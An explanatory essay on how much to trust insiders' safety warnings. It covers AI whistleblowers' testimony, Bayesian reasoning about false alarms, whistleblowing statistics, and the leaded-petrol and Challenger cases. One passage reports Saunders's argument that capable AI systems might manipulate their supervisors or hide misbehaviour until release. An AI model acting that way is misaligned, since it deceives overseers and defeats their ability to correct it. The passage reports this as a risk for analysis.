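# How credibility is assigned to technical insiders who raise safety alarms

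## What is being judged when an insider raises an alarm?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and told the public that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Most readers of such a warning cannot check it, because they have no access to the company's systems, and many could not interpret them if they did. They have to decide how far to trust the warner, often while other people who know the same technology and earn their living from it tell them there is little to worry about. The problem is older than AI, and philosophers, psychologists and whistleblowing researchers have each worked on parts of it.

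### Insiders and whistleblowers

A technical insider is someone whose work on a technology gives them knowledge of it that outsiders lack. The term includes engineers who run tests, but also people like Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023. She later described the industry to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024). Her inside knowledge mostly concerned how AI companies make decisions and what their researchers expect. An engineer would be a better witness on the inner workings of a model.

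A whistleblower is a present or former member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, whose 1985 definition most researchers use, limited the disclosure to "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* records a narrower definition, which requires a whistleblower to release non-public information as a moral protest. Only some whistleblowers are technical insiders. An accountant who reports fraud at a chip maker is not one, and a university physicist who warns about a reactor design at a conference is a technical insider but not a whistleblower. Journalists use the word loosely. The headline of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) uses "whistleblower" for Coxon, who told the interviewer that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

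Whether an insider counts as a whistleblower can affect their legal protection. In 2024 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", objecting that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, signed the letter and appended it to *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), which he gave at the same hearing as Toner. Protection also depends on the employer. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), existing protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, and private companies build most of the large general-purpose AI models. An engineer at such a company may therefore have little protection when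 warning about a lawful product, even if they know a great deal about it.

### What the insider saw, what colleagues believe, what will happen

A single warning usually bundles together claims that need different kinds of evidence. Saunders made three kinds within a few minutes of speech.

He told the senators he had seen security holes at OpenAI that, for long periods, would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. An outsider could hardly have known this, so his credibility on this point rests almost entirely on his inside access. Other engineers or the company's own records could confirm or refute the claim.

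He also reported that he and others who had resigned doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time for the systems it was trying to build. Much of Toner's testimony also describes what insiders think. She said that the scientists and engineers building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as smart as a human, consider it an entirely serious goal, which many expect to reach within 10 or 20 years and some within one to three. Outsiders often treat it as science fiction or a marketing ploy. Insiders have the advantage of hearing what people say in private, but they may not hear a representative range of views. People choose whom they confide in, and someone who leaves over safety may have spent more time than most with others who were worried. Outsiders can test such reports by asking the colleagues. After Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill us all,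 two senior researchers at Anthropic publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Their agreement is good evidence of what AI researchers believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true.

Finally, Saunders made a forecast. He thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years from the hearing, or by September 2027. Inside access helps somewhat with such a forecast, because a person who has used an unreleased model knows where the technology stands today. The "Right to Warn" letter notes that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do. But the forecast also depends on things no insider has seen, such as whether present methods keep working and what competitors and governments do next. Toner told the senators that experts "disagree wildly on what to expect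 in the future" and that no high-quality, neutral method exists for deciding between them. She added that she did not know how long there was to prepare.

*Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) describes an overburdened family doctor whose patients ask questions that call for a specialist. The doctor is their only source and so must try to answer, and the patients assume the doctor knows enough to do so. They therefore believe the doctor more than the doctor's knowledge warrants, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls credibility excess. A listener who confirms an engineer's report of security holes and then adopts the engineer's date for AGI makes the same mistake as the patients. Rejecting the report of the holes because the date sounds absurd is just as much a mistake.

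### Credibility, testimony and argument

Credibility is how far a speaker's word counts as evidence, and it depends on competence and sincerity. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) says that a reliable informant must have genuine information and intend to share it. An engineer can therefore mislead by honestly misreading a test or by lying about a result she understood. Competence and sincerity also vary with the subject and the occasion. In the paper's example, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but a less reliable one when she has a print of her own to sell.

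Judging each speaker afresh on each topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which Willis and Todorov showed participants photographs of faces and asked how trustworthy each person was. Ratings made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. Sperber and colleagues also review research showing that even trained people have trouble spotting liars from their behaviour. Seeming sincere on television is therefore rather weak evidence that a witness is telling the truth.

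Fricker argues that a hearer should match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is offering the truth. If she gives him less, he suffers a credibility deficit. This can happen innocently, when she has a false belief about his expertise or motives. Fricker imagines an ethicist who discounts a man's opinion on a question in moral philosophy because a university website lists him under medical sciences, when he is a medical ethicist. When prejudice about the speaker's identity causes the deficit, Fricker calls it testimonial injustice.

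Competence and sincerity matter so much because a warning is often testimony, a statement that others are asked to believe on the speaker's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) uses the example of a driver who rightly follows a stranger's directions to a petrol station, although the stranger gives no reasons and the driver asks for none. On this view, under normal conditions, a hearer may accept what a speaker asserts unless there is some special reason to object. A controversial or self-serving assertion supplies such a reason, and an insider's alarm is nearly always controversial, so its audience cannot accept it by default.

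An argument does not require trust in the speaker. In a passage that Sperber and colleagues quote, the philosopher Paul Grice wrote that when a speaker (U) sets out premises and a conclusion, "The premises, not trust in U, are supposed to do the work". A sound proof is believable even from a known liar. Saunders gave the senators an argument as well as his testimony. He said that human supervisors train current AI systems by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing. A more capable system might find new ways to manipulate its supervisors, or hide misbehaviour until after release, so he argued that developers will need new methods for such systems. Anyone can look up how developers train models and then ask whether the conclusion follows. Saunders's honesty does not affect the result, though it matters a great deal to his claims about the security holes. An ad hominem reply, one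 that addresses the person making a claim, can therefore be relevant to the testimony in a speech but not to the argument.

Real warnings tend to rest an argument that anyone can follow on a premise that only the insider can vouch for. Documents can reduce the need to rely on the insider's word. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you believe that Joan is in Arkansas because Mary told you. Once a card arrives from Joan with an Arkansas postmark, you hardly depend on Mary at all.

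Sperber and colleagues observe that when a claim from a trusted source clashes with what a hearer already believes, the hearer must give up some of the belief or some of the trust, and distrusting the source is sometimes easier. For someone who finds a catastrophe hard to imagine, deciding that the engineer is unreliable is easier than rethinking the technology. The engineer may in fact be unreliable, and probability theory gives a way to work out how much the engineer's word should count.

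### How far a warning should move a listener

The tool is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The theorem then reads:

odds of danger after the warning = odds of danger before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. In medical screening, it is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003).

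Take some invented figures. Before anyone speaks, there is a 5% chance that a new technology is seriously dangerous. Insiders warn in 60% of dangerous cases. They also warn in 20% of safe ones, because somebody misreads the data, say, or bears a grudge. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, which is 3. Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 3 gives 3 to 19, or 3 chances in 22, and so the probability of danger rises from 5% to about 13.6%. The same sum for 1,000 technologies looks like this:

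| | Insiders warn | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Safe | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 warnings, 30 are right, so the base rate of correct warnings in this imaginary world is again 13.6%. It is low because safe technologies are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a modest rate of mistaken warnings produces more false warnings than true ones. A warning is therefore probably wrong, but it is still informative, because a technology that draws one is nearly three times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. Silence is informative too, since only 20 of the 780 technologies that drew no warning are dangerous, or about 2.6%.

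If insiders also warn in 60% of safe cases, they still catch 30 of the 50 dangers but raise 570 mistaken alarms. Only 30 of the 600 warnings are then correct, or 5%, which is the probability of danger the listener started with. The likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning carries no information. A warning is stronger evidence the more likely the insider would have been to keep quiet if the technology were safe. "These people always say that" is therefore a serious objection when it is true, but anyone who makes it has to show that the insiders would say the same about a safe system. Both parts of credibility affect the likelihood ratio, which moves towards 1 if an engineer cannot tell a dangerous system from a safe one or raises the alarm for attention whatever the tests show.

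The theorem also explains why some disagreements can look like bad faith. If two listeners both accept a likelihood ratio of 3, one who starts at a 0.1% chance of danger ends at about 0.3%, while one who starts at 30% ends at about 56%. They agree on how far to believe the insider, but they will want different things done because they started with different estimates of the danger.

### False alarms and misses

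A false alarm is a warning of a danger that was not there. A miss is a real danger that nobody acted on. If people act on every warning in the table and do nothing when there is no warning, they get 190 false alarms and 20 misses.

Suppose confidentiality agreements and fear of career damage then silence half of the insiders who would have spoken, in dangerous and safe cases alike. Warnings now come in 30% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones, so false alarms fall from 190 to 95 and misses rise from 20 to 35. The likelihood ratio is still 3, so each warning deserves as much belief as before, but silence is less reassuring because the chance of danger when no one warns rises from 2.6% to 3.9%. If insiders instead grow bolder and warn in 90% of dangerous cases and 50% of safe ones, misses fall to 5 and false alarms rise to 475. The balance also depends on how likely danger must be before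 the audience acts. Listeners who require at least a 20% chance of danger will ignore all 220 of the original warnings, so they will respond to no false alarms but miss all 50 dangers.

Scurich (2022) explains the underlying difficulty in a discussion of algorithms that try to identify dangerous people. However accurate the algorithm is, it will score some harmless people higher than some dangerous ones, so if officials lower the threshold to miss fewer dangerous people, they will flag more harmless ones. Test results on a new technology overlap in the same way, because some safe systems produce alarming results and some dangerous ones look fine. An engineer therefore has to choose how bad a result must be before speaking up.

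Better evidence can reduce both misses and false alarms, which moving the warning threshold alone cannot do. In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan distinguish between making a yes-or-no diagnosis more accurate and setting its threshold to find true cases without an unreasonable number of false alarms. If outside inspectors could raise the warning rate in dangerous cases to 80% and cut it in safe cases to 10%, misses would fall to 10 and false alarms to 95.

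The threshold for acting on a warning should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. In the original example, 3 of every 22 warnings are right and 19 are wrong. Acting on all of them is worthwhile if a missed danger does more than 19/3, or about 6.3, times as much harm as a false alarm, assuming that action averts the danger. Delaying work for some weeks to prevent a fatal accident easily meets this condition, but permanently giving up a useful technology might not.

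Institutions whose job is to issue warnings face the same choice. A team at IDA, a US non-profit research organisation, found that since 2011 the National Weather Service had met its goal for reducing false alarms in nine of 12 years, but had consistently missed its goals for detecting tornadoes and for giving people enough notice. Forecasters who had raised their threshold for issuing warnings would produce this pattern, though it could have other causes. False alarms send people to shelter needlessly, and they may also damage the forecasters' credibility. Sperber and colleagues report that when one vervet or rhesus monkey keeps giving false alarm calls, the others stop responding to its calls. If human audiences behave at all similarly, the 190 false alarms in the table also make it less likely that anyone will listen to the 30 correct warnings.

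## How often do insiders' warnings turn out to be right?

The 13.6% in that table came from invented figures. Real figures exist for complaints employees make inside companies and, less usefully, for tips to financial regulators. There seems to be no comparable figure for engineers who predict that a new technology will do harm, so anyone who wants a base rate for such warnings has to use one from elsewhere.

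### Complaints inside companies

The largest collection of internal complaints belongs to NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines and software for handling reports. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. The median organisation substantiated 44% of the allegations on which it reached a finding, down from a record 46% the year before. The median rate was 50% for reporters who gave their names and 34% for anonymous ones.

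The middle half of organisations substantiated between 28% and 62% of reports, and a tenth substantiated 8% or less. The rate also varies greatly with the subject of the complaint. The rates below pool all reports of each type, so large organisations carry more weight in them than in the medians.

| Type of report, 2025 | Substantiated | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% | 7% |
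| Data privacy and protection | 74% | 8% |
| Product quality and safety | 69% | 18% |
| Environment | 67% | 26% |
| Health and safety | 64% | 30% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 46% | 29% |
| Discrimination | 32% | 40% |
| Retaliation | 16% | 31% |

Safety complaints are confirmed relatively often. If an employee reports a blocked fire exit, somebody can go and look at it. A complaint that a manager passed someone over for promotion out of revenge is much harder to confirm because it depends on the manager's motives.

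The share of reports that are substantiated can differ from the share that are true. NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if an investigation finds it correct or partly correct, so an engineer's report of ten falsified tests counts even if there was only one. NAVEX also leaves out reports that contain too little information for a finding. If an organisation receives 100 reports, confirms 35, rejects 45 and cannot decide about 20, its substantiation rate is 35 out of 80, or about 44%. Assuming those 80 findings were correct, the true share could be anywhere from 35%, if all the undecided reports were wrong, to 55%, if they were all right.

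Those mistakes are hard to estimate because the organisation that receives the complaint also judges it. To uphold a retaliation complaint, an employer must find that its own managers punished someone for speaking up. The 16% rate may mean that many employees mistake ordinary bad treatment for retaliation, or that employers rarely find against themselves. A decline in employees' ability to spot false accounts is also unlikely to explain why the figure for accounting complaints fell from 61% to 46% in a single year. Changes in how companies classify or investigate complaints, or in which companies receive most of them, seem more likely causes.

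Named reports may be confirmed more often than anonymous ones because people who sign their names are more honest or have better evidence. Investigators can also go back to a named reporter with questions, whereas in the median organisation only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. The type of complaint may matter too, since the table shows that anonymity is rare for some of the types that are easiest to confirm. A listener can reasonably give somewhat less weight to an anonymous report when nobody can question the reporter, but a third of anonymous reports are still confirmed at least in part.

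### Tips to a regulator

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to a successful case with penalties of over $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips that year and 48 award recipients, who shared more than $60 million. That is about one recipient for every 560 tips, which makes whistleblowers look almost always wrong.

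This ratio is misleading for several reasons. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips, after sending over 14,000 the year before. Without their tips, the ratio is closer to one in 310. The awards were also for earlier tips, since the SEC has to win a case before it pays anyone. A tip can also be accurate without earning an award. The SEC turned down 275 people in 2025, and its listed reasons for refusing awards include that a claimant spoke up only after investigators had asked, or supplied information that the staff never used. Finally, not all the tipsters are insiders, because the rules also allow awards for a person's own analysis.

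The number of cases brought is no better as a measure of accuracy. In fiscal 2025 the SEC filed 456 enforcement actions and closed 1,095 matters without one, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). It had never before disclosed the number of matters closed this way. Investigators close matters because the suspicion was wrong, but also because the evidence is thin or the staff are busy, and many matters do not begin with a whistleblower. The following year the SEC (2026) filed only 348 actions, yet whistleblower awards rose to 65, worth more than $158 million, as Smoak (2026) reports for the law firm Constantine in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The number of awards evidently depends on how the agency works through its backlog and applies its rules, so it gives at most a minimum for the number of tips that were right.

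### What insiders contribute

Another approach is to start from known wrongdoing and ask who exposed it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers all 216 reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, or roughly 37. No other group exposed many more, and auditors and the SEC exposed fewer. A 2007 draft of the paper put employees at 19%, auditors at 14% and the SEC at 6%.

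Because every case in the sample was a reported fraud, the study cannot show how often employees raise false alarms. The sample excludes employees who wrongly accused honest companies, as well as frauds that nobody exposed. It does show what a company or regulator would lose by ignoring employees, since auditors and officials missed most of these frauds. The 2007 draft also reports that where the law pays people for exposing frauds against the government, the money affected detection without increasing frivolous suits. If that is right, a reward can bring out more true reports without a matching rise in false ones.

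*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms that made more use of their reporting systems got into less legal trouble later, whereas they might have got into more if complaints were simply a sign of wrongdoing. In 2018 figures published in NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, an increase in use of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much firms differ) was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over three years and 20.4% lower settlements. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, "use" covered how many employees took part, how much information they gave, and how often managers followed up.

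This fits the idea that many reports identify real problems that managers can fix before they reach a court, but it does not prove it. The firms that used their systems most were also more profitable and had been in business longer, so good management may explain both the reports and the fewer legal problems. Managers can also settle a grievance early whether or not the complaint was accurate. And NAVEX, which supplied the data, has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The study gives stronger evidence that the number of complaints is a poor guide to how much is wrong, so an engineering company whose staff complain constantly may be safer than a competitor that receives no complaints. Some executives told the researchers that their goal was zero reports, which a firm can reach by never telling its employees that the hotline exists.

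### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Company hotlines mostly deal with conduct at work. For health and environmental hazards, the best-known count is in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They collected 88 cases that someone had called a needless scare or over-regulation, and checked each against the scientific literature, starting with the findings of international expert panels. The danger was real in about a third of the cases, and the evidence was still unsettled in another third. Only four met their definition of a false positive: the mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, US restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return.

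The 88 cases show how often accusations of a false alarm hold up, not that 95% of all alarms are justified. Hansen and Tickner found the cases by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and most came from four works, several of them by prominent critics of regulation. Critics probably pick their clearest examples, so it is striking that so many failed. But the result is little evidence about the thousands of warnings that critics left out because they were either obviously right or too obscure to be worth attacking.

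The result also depends heavily on the definition of a false positive, which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had already used in *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (2007). A case counts only if a government acted against the suspected danger and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger did not exist. The first condition excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, and 10 of the 12 authors who could have defended the original article withdrew their support for its findings. But health agencies never restricted the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner file the case under "unregulated alarms". That makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but for someone deciding whether to believe a doctor who raises an alarm, the case is one of the clearest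 examples of a false one.

The second condition means that an undecided case never counts against the people who gave the warning. The possible link between mobile phones and brain cancer is treated as undecided, although most of the studies that the chapter cites had found no association. A fairly limited harm can also be enough to make a risk "real". Critics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A US government programme found no known damage in most forest ecosystems, but did find damage in some highly sensitive ones, and Hansen and Tickner count the case as a real risk. They are right that the danger existed, but the original warnings may still have misjudged its size, which is often what matters when someone has to decide how much to spend on prevention.

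The share of false alarms depends heavily on how we define one. About a third of the 88 cases, or roughly 29, were real risks, another 29 were undecided, and the other 30 included the four false positives. If we set aside the undecided cases and count all 30 others as false alarms, about half of the remaining 59 alarms were false. That share is too high, since some of the 30 involved genuine dangers of another kind.

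Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", their term for misses. That comparison depends on how people gathered the cases. The first volume of *Late lessons* consisted entirely of misses. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones, but that request can't show how common false positives are. It is safer to conclude that lists of past scares are unreliable, so anyone who dismisses a new warning by citing old ones that "came to nothing" should check that they did.

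### Which warnings people remember

Every collection of famous warnings has a similar problem. After a disaster, journalists and official inquiries look for someone who predicted it and usually find one, but nobody looks for the engineer who predicted a disaster that never happened. The table of 1,000 technologies had 30 correct warnings and 190 mistaken ones. If historians recorded 80% of the correct warnings and 10% of the mistaken ones, their books would contain 24 correct warnings and 19 mistaken ones. A reader would conclude that warnings are right 56% of the time, when the true figure is 13.6%.

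Warnings that people heed can distort the record the other way. If prompt action prevents the harm in 15 of the 30 dangerous cases, and everyone assumes there was never any danger, the apparent success rate falls to 15 out of 220, or about 7%. Hansen and Tickner give the example of nitrites, which manufacturers use to cure bacon. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. US officials did not ban them, because they also prevent botulism, but in 1978 ordered producers to use less and to add a form of vitamin C that blocks the reaction. Residual nitrite in cured meat is now about a fifth of its former level. Two critics later listed the episode among the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. The lack of harm doesn't prove the warning right either, because nobody can observe what would have happened if people had gone on eating the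 old bacon. Evaluators can settle the question by checking whether the mechanism was real and whether the remedy acted on it.

Hindsight bias adds to the difficulty, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told a particular outcome judged it more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. After an accident, a memo that was one of dozens on a manager's desk looks like an unmistakable alarm, so its writer seems more certain, and the managers who set it aside more foolish, than they were.

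In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy, a former diplomat and security official, studied people who had foreseen disasters such as Hurricane Katrina, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They concluded from these cases that a warner who deserves a hearing has proven technical expertise, argues from data, questions received opinion, feels personally responsible, and is often anxious and sometimes off-putting. They also list features of the warning and its audience, such as the fact that nothing like the predicted disaster has happened before.

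Clarke and Eddy's list of signs helps explain why people ignored correct warnings. An official who knows that colleagues dismiss unprecedented events, or avoid awkward people, can guard against both habits. The list is much less useful for telling good warners from bad ones, because Clarke and Eddy drew it largely from people who had turned out to be right. If 80% of vindicated warners are anxious experts with plenty of data, a listener still needs to know the share among warners who were wrong. If that is also 80%, the likelihood ratio is 1, and these traits don't help separate the two groups. Expertise and good data probably do improve the odds that a warning is right, for reasons unrelated to the book's sample. There is less reason to expect that of an off-putting manner, and most people who wrongly predict disasters also predict unprecedented ones.

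Clarke and Eddy also applied their marks to dangers that were still unresolved in 2017, including pandemics and AI. That is a fairer test, since they had to commit themselves before knowing the outcome. A pandemic arrived in 2020, but many people had predicted one, and a single success cannot show that the marks identify the people whose warnings will prove right. A proper test would apply the marks to many warnings, chosen without regard to outcome, and then wait to see which proved right.

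### From past misconduct to new dangers

None of these figures transfers easily to an engineer's warning that a technology will cause a catastrophe. When an employee reports falsified records, investigators can check the records, and in 2025 the median organisation typically closed a case in 28 days. A forecast may take decades to come true or fail, and people change the technology in the meantime, sometimes because of the warning. If an engineer gives a 20% chance of disaster and none occurs, the estimate was not necessarily wrong. Only a long series of such forecasts would show whether events the engineer rates at 20% happen about 20% of the time.

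Evidence that looks strong can also mislead forecasters. In early 1976, a new flu strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 infected soldiers at an American army base. Every new strain that government scientists knew of had caused a major epidemic, so they recommended vaccinating the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Those scientists could at least reason from past flu outbreaks, while someone forecasting the effects of an entirely new technology has no such record.

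The rarity of disasters also lowers the share of warnings that turn out to be right. If NAVEX's 44% reflects the true share of correct complaints, and the likelihood ratio of a complaint is 3, as in the earlier example, Bayes' theorem implies that the suspected problem was real in about 21% of cases before anyone spoke. If equally perceptive and honest people were asked about a danger that is real in only 1% of cases, their warnings would be right about 3% of the time, solely because the danger is rarer. A low success rate for predictions of catastrophe therefore does not prove that the people who make them are fools.

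NAVEX's data are still useful for judging statements of present fact. Saunders's claim about OpenAI's security holes resembles the data-protection complaints in NAVEX's collection, 74% of which companies substantiated. The match is loose, because he spoke publicly after leaving the company, while the complainants reported to their own employers. Still, the substantiation rate is a reason to take such a claim seriously before anyone investigates it. The collection has no complaints like his AGI forecast, so a base rate for that would have to come from the record of similar forecasts.

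## How were past warnings from engineers and scientists judged?

When someone has to rule on a warning before the facts are known, the decision depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. Suppose one regulator stops a product only if critics show that serious harm is at least 95% likely, and another allows it only if the maker shows that harm is at most 5% likely. They will disagree about every product whose likelihood of harm falls between those thresholds, so if the evidence points to a 40% chance of harm, the first will allow sales and the second will forbid them.

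Six well-known warnings show how people have set this burden in practice and whether anyone checked the warner's argument. The warner was right in four of them, but these chosen cases cannot show how often warners are right, because people remember such cases for how they ended.

### Lead in petrol

In the early 1920s, engineers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped car engines from "knocking", which allowed more powerful engines. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the compound, five of the 49 workers died and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). New York City and several states banned the fuel. The US Surgeon General then called scientists, companies and trade unions to a one-day conference in Washington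 on 20 May 1925, which is recorded in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925).

Everyone agreed that the concentrated compound could kill, but they disagreed about the exhaust from ordinary leaded petrol. The petrol contained about one part of the compound to 1,300 of fuel. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, used his measurements of carbon monoxide in city streets to estimate that someone who spent ten hours a day in heavy traffic would breathe in about half a milligram of lead. One authority had put the daily dose that would almost certainly cause poisoning at one milligram, and garage workers would get much more than people in the street. Henderson conceded that the amount would be lower if some of the lead stuck in the silencer. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial poisons, added that lead builds up slowly and rarely causes striking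 symptoms. She said that a company might control it inside a factory, but nobody could control it across a whole country. Neither scientist was a company insider, but both knew far more about poisons than most insiders did.

Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, presented experiments on animals. He had put leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated for comparison. Both groups' bodies contained almost the same amount of lead, because the animals had shared a room with returned cans of the concentrated fluid and contaminated dust had reached all of them. Kehoe admitted that this had ruined the measurements, but he still thought it significant that no animal showed clear signs of poisoning. Henderson concluded instead that lead left lying about gets into bodies nobody meant to expose. Kehoe answered that petrol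 would never produce dust like that, and he may have been right, but his experiment could no longer show it.

The companies' best evidence was that thousands of filling stations had sold the fuel for two years with no known illness among their staff. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a group that advised trade unions, replied that she had heard of only 30 medical examinations among at least 30,000 people who handled it. A random sample of 30 would contain no cases about 4% of the time if a tenth of the workers were being poisoned, and more than half the time if one in 50 were. Henderson also doubted that one ordinary doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case.

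Kehoe then set out the rule that the industry followed for the next four decades. He promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard", but said that nobody should discard such a valuable material "on the basis of opinions". Frank Howard of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" and also asked for facts rather than fears. Joseph Aub of Harvard, who calculated that cars might scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year over the United States, thought that someone should first prove this harmless.

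Demanding proof of harm favored the companies selling leaded gasoline. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) points out that proof of a slow poisoning takes many years, during which sales continue. If the lead turned out to be harmful, the public would already have absorbed it. Critics also had little evidence of their own, because most of the data came from the industry or from government research it had paid for. Under a 1924 contract, the Ethyl corporation could veto what the US Bureau of Mines published about the fuel.

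The company had already suspended sales, and the conference led the Surgeon General to appoint seven independent experts to check the argument. They compared 252 men with different exposures to lead and reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's sale and use. They also warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further research. Seven months was too short to detect the gradual harm that Hamilton and Henderson had described. The government never funded the further research, and Kehoe continued it with industry money.

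Kehoe then found lead in people who supposedly had no exposure to leaded petrol, and concluded that it was a natural part of the body. But Kehoe's comparison groups were workers elsewhere in a plant that handled the compound and Mexican villagers who ate from lead-containing pottery, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998). The guinea pig experiment had failed for much the same reason. In the 1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson, working in an exceptionally clean laboratory, showed that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before industry. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits in 1972, it decided that the law did not require "irrefutable evidence of harm", according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. By then American cars were emitting more than 270,000 tons of lead a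 year, over five times Aub's estimate. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* lists lead's effects, which include lower IQ in children, and heart disease and early death in adults.

### The launch of Challenger

Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings at every joint to keep hot gas in. Ignition pushed the joint slightly open, so the rings had to spring outwards almost instantly to seal it. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1" from December 1982, meaning that it had no backup and its failure could destroy the vehicle.

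In 1985 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, found that in one nozzle joint the first sealing ring had never sealed and gas had eroded the second. On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, the company's seal specialist, warned Robert Lund, its vice president of engineering, that the same thing could happen in a joint between two booster segments. In his memo, published by the Online Ethics Center, he wrote that it would then be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and that the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Boisjoly's boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE" and few people saw it. The memo led the company to form an official team to work on the seals, but NASA kept flying the shuttle in the meantime.

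On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger was due to lift off, forecasters expected an overnight low of 18°F (−8°C). In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls inspecting the boosters from the coldest earlier launch, when the O-ring seals were at 53°F (12°C), and finding that a large amount of hot gas had blown past one of them. Thiokol had also squeezed O-rings in the laboratory and timed their recovery. At 75°F, a ring lost contact with the surface for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F in a teleconference with NASA.

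NASA's managers objected that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. They asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger. He could not, and said only that the cold was a move "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation not to launch without polling the engineers. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

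Boisjoly and Lund testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) that a contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. The night before the launch, they felt they had to prove instead that it would fail, and they had too little data to do so.

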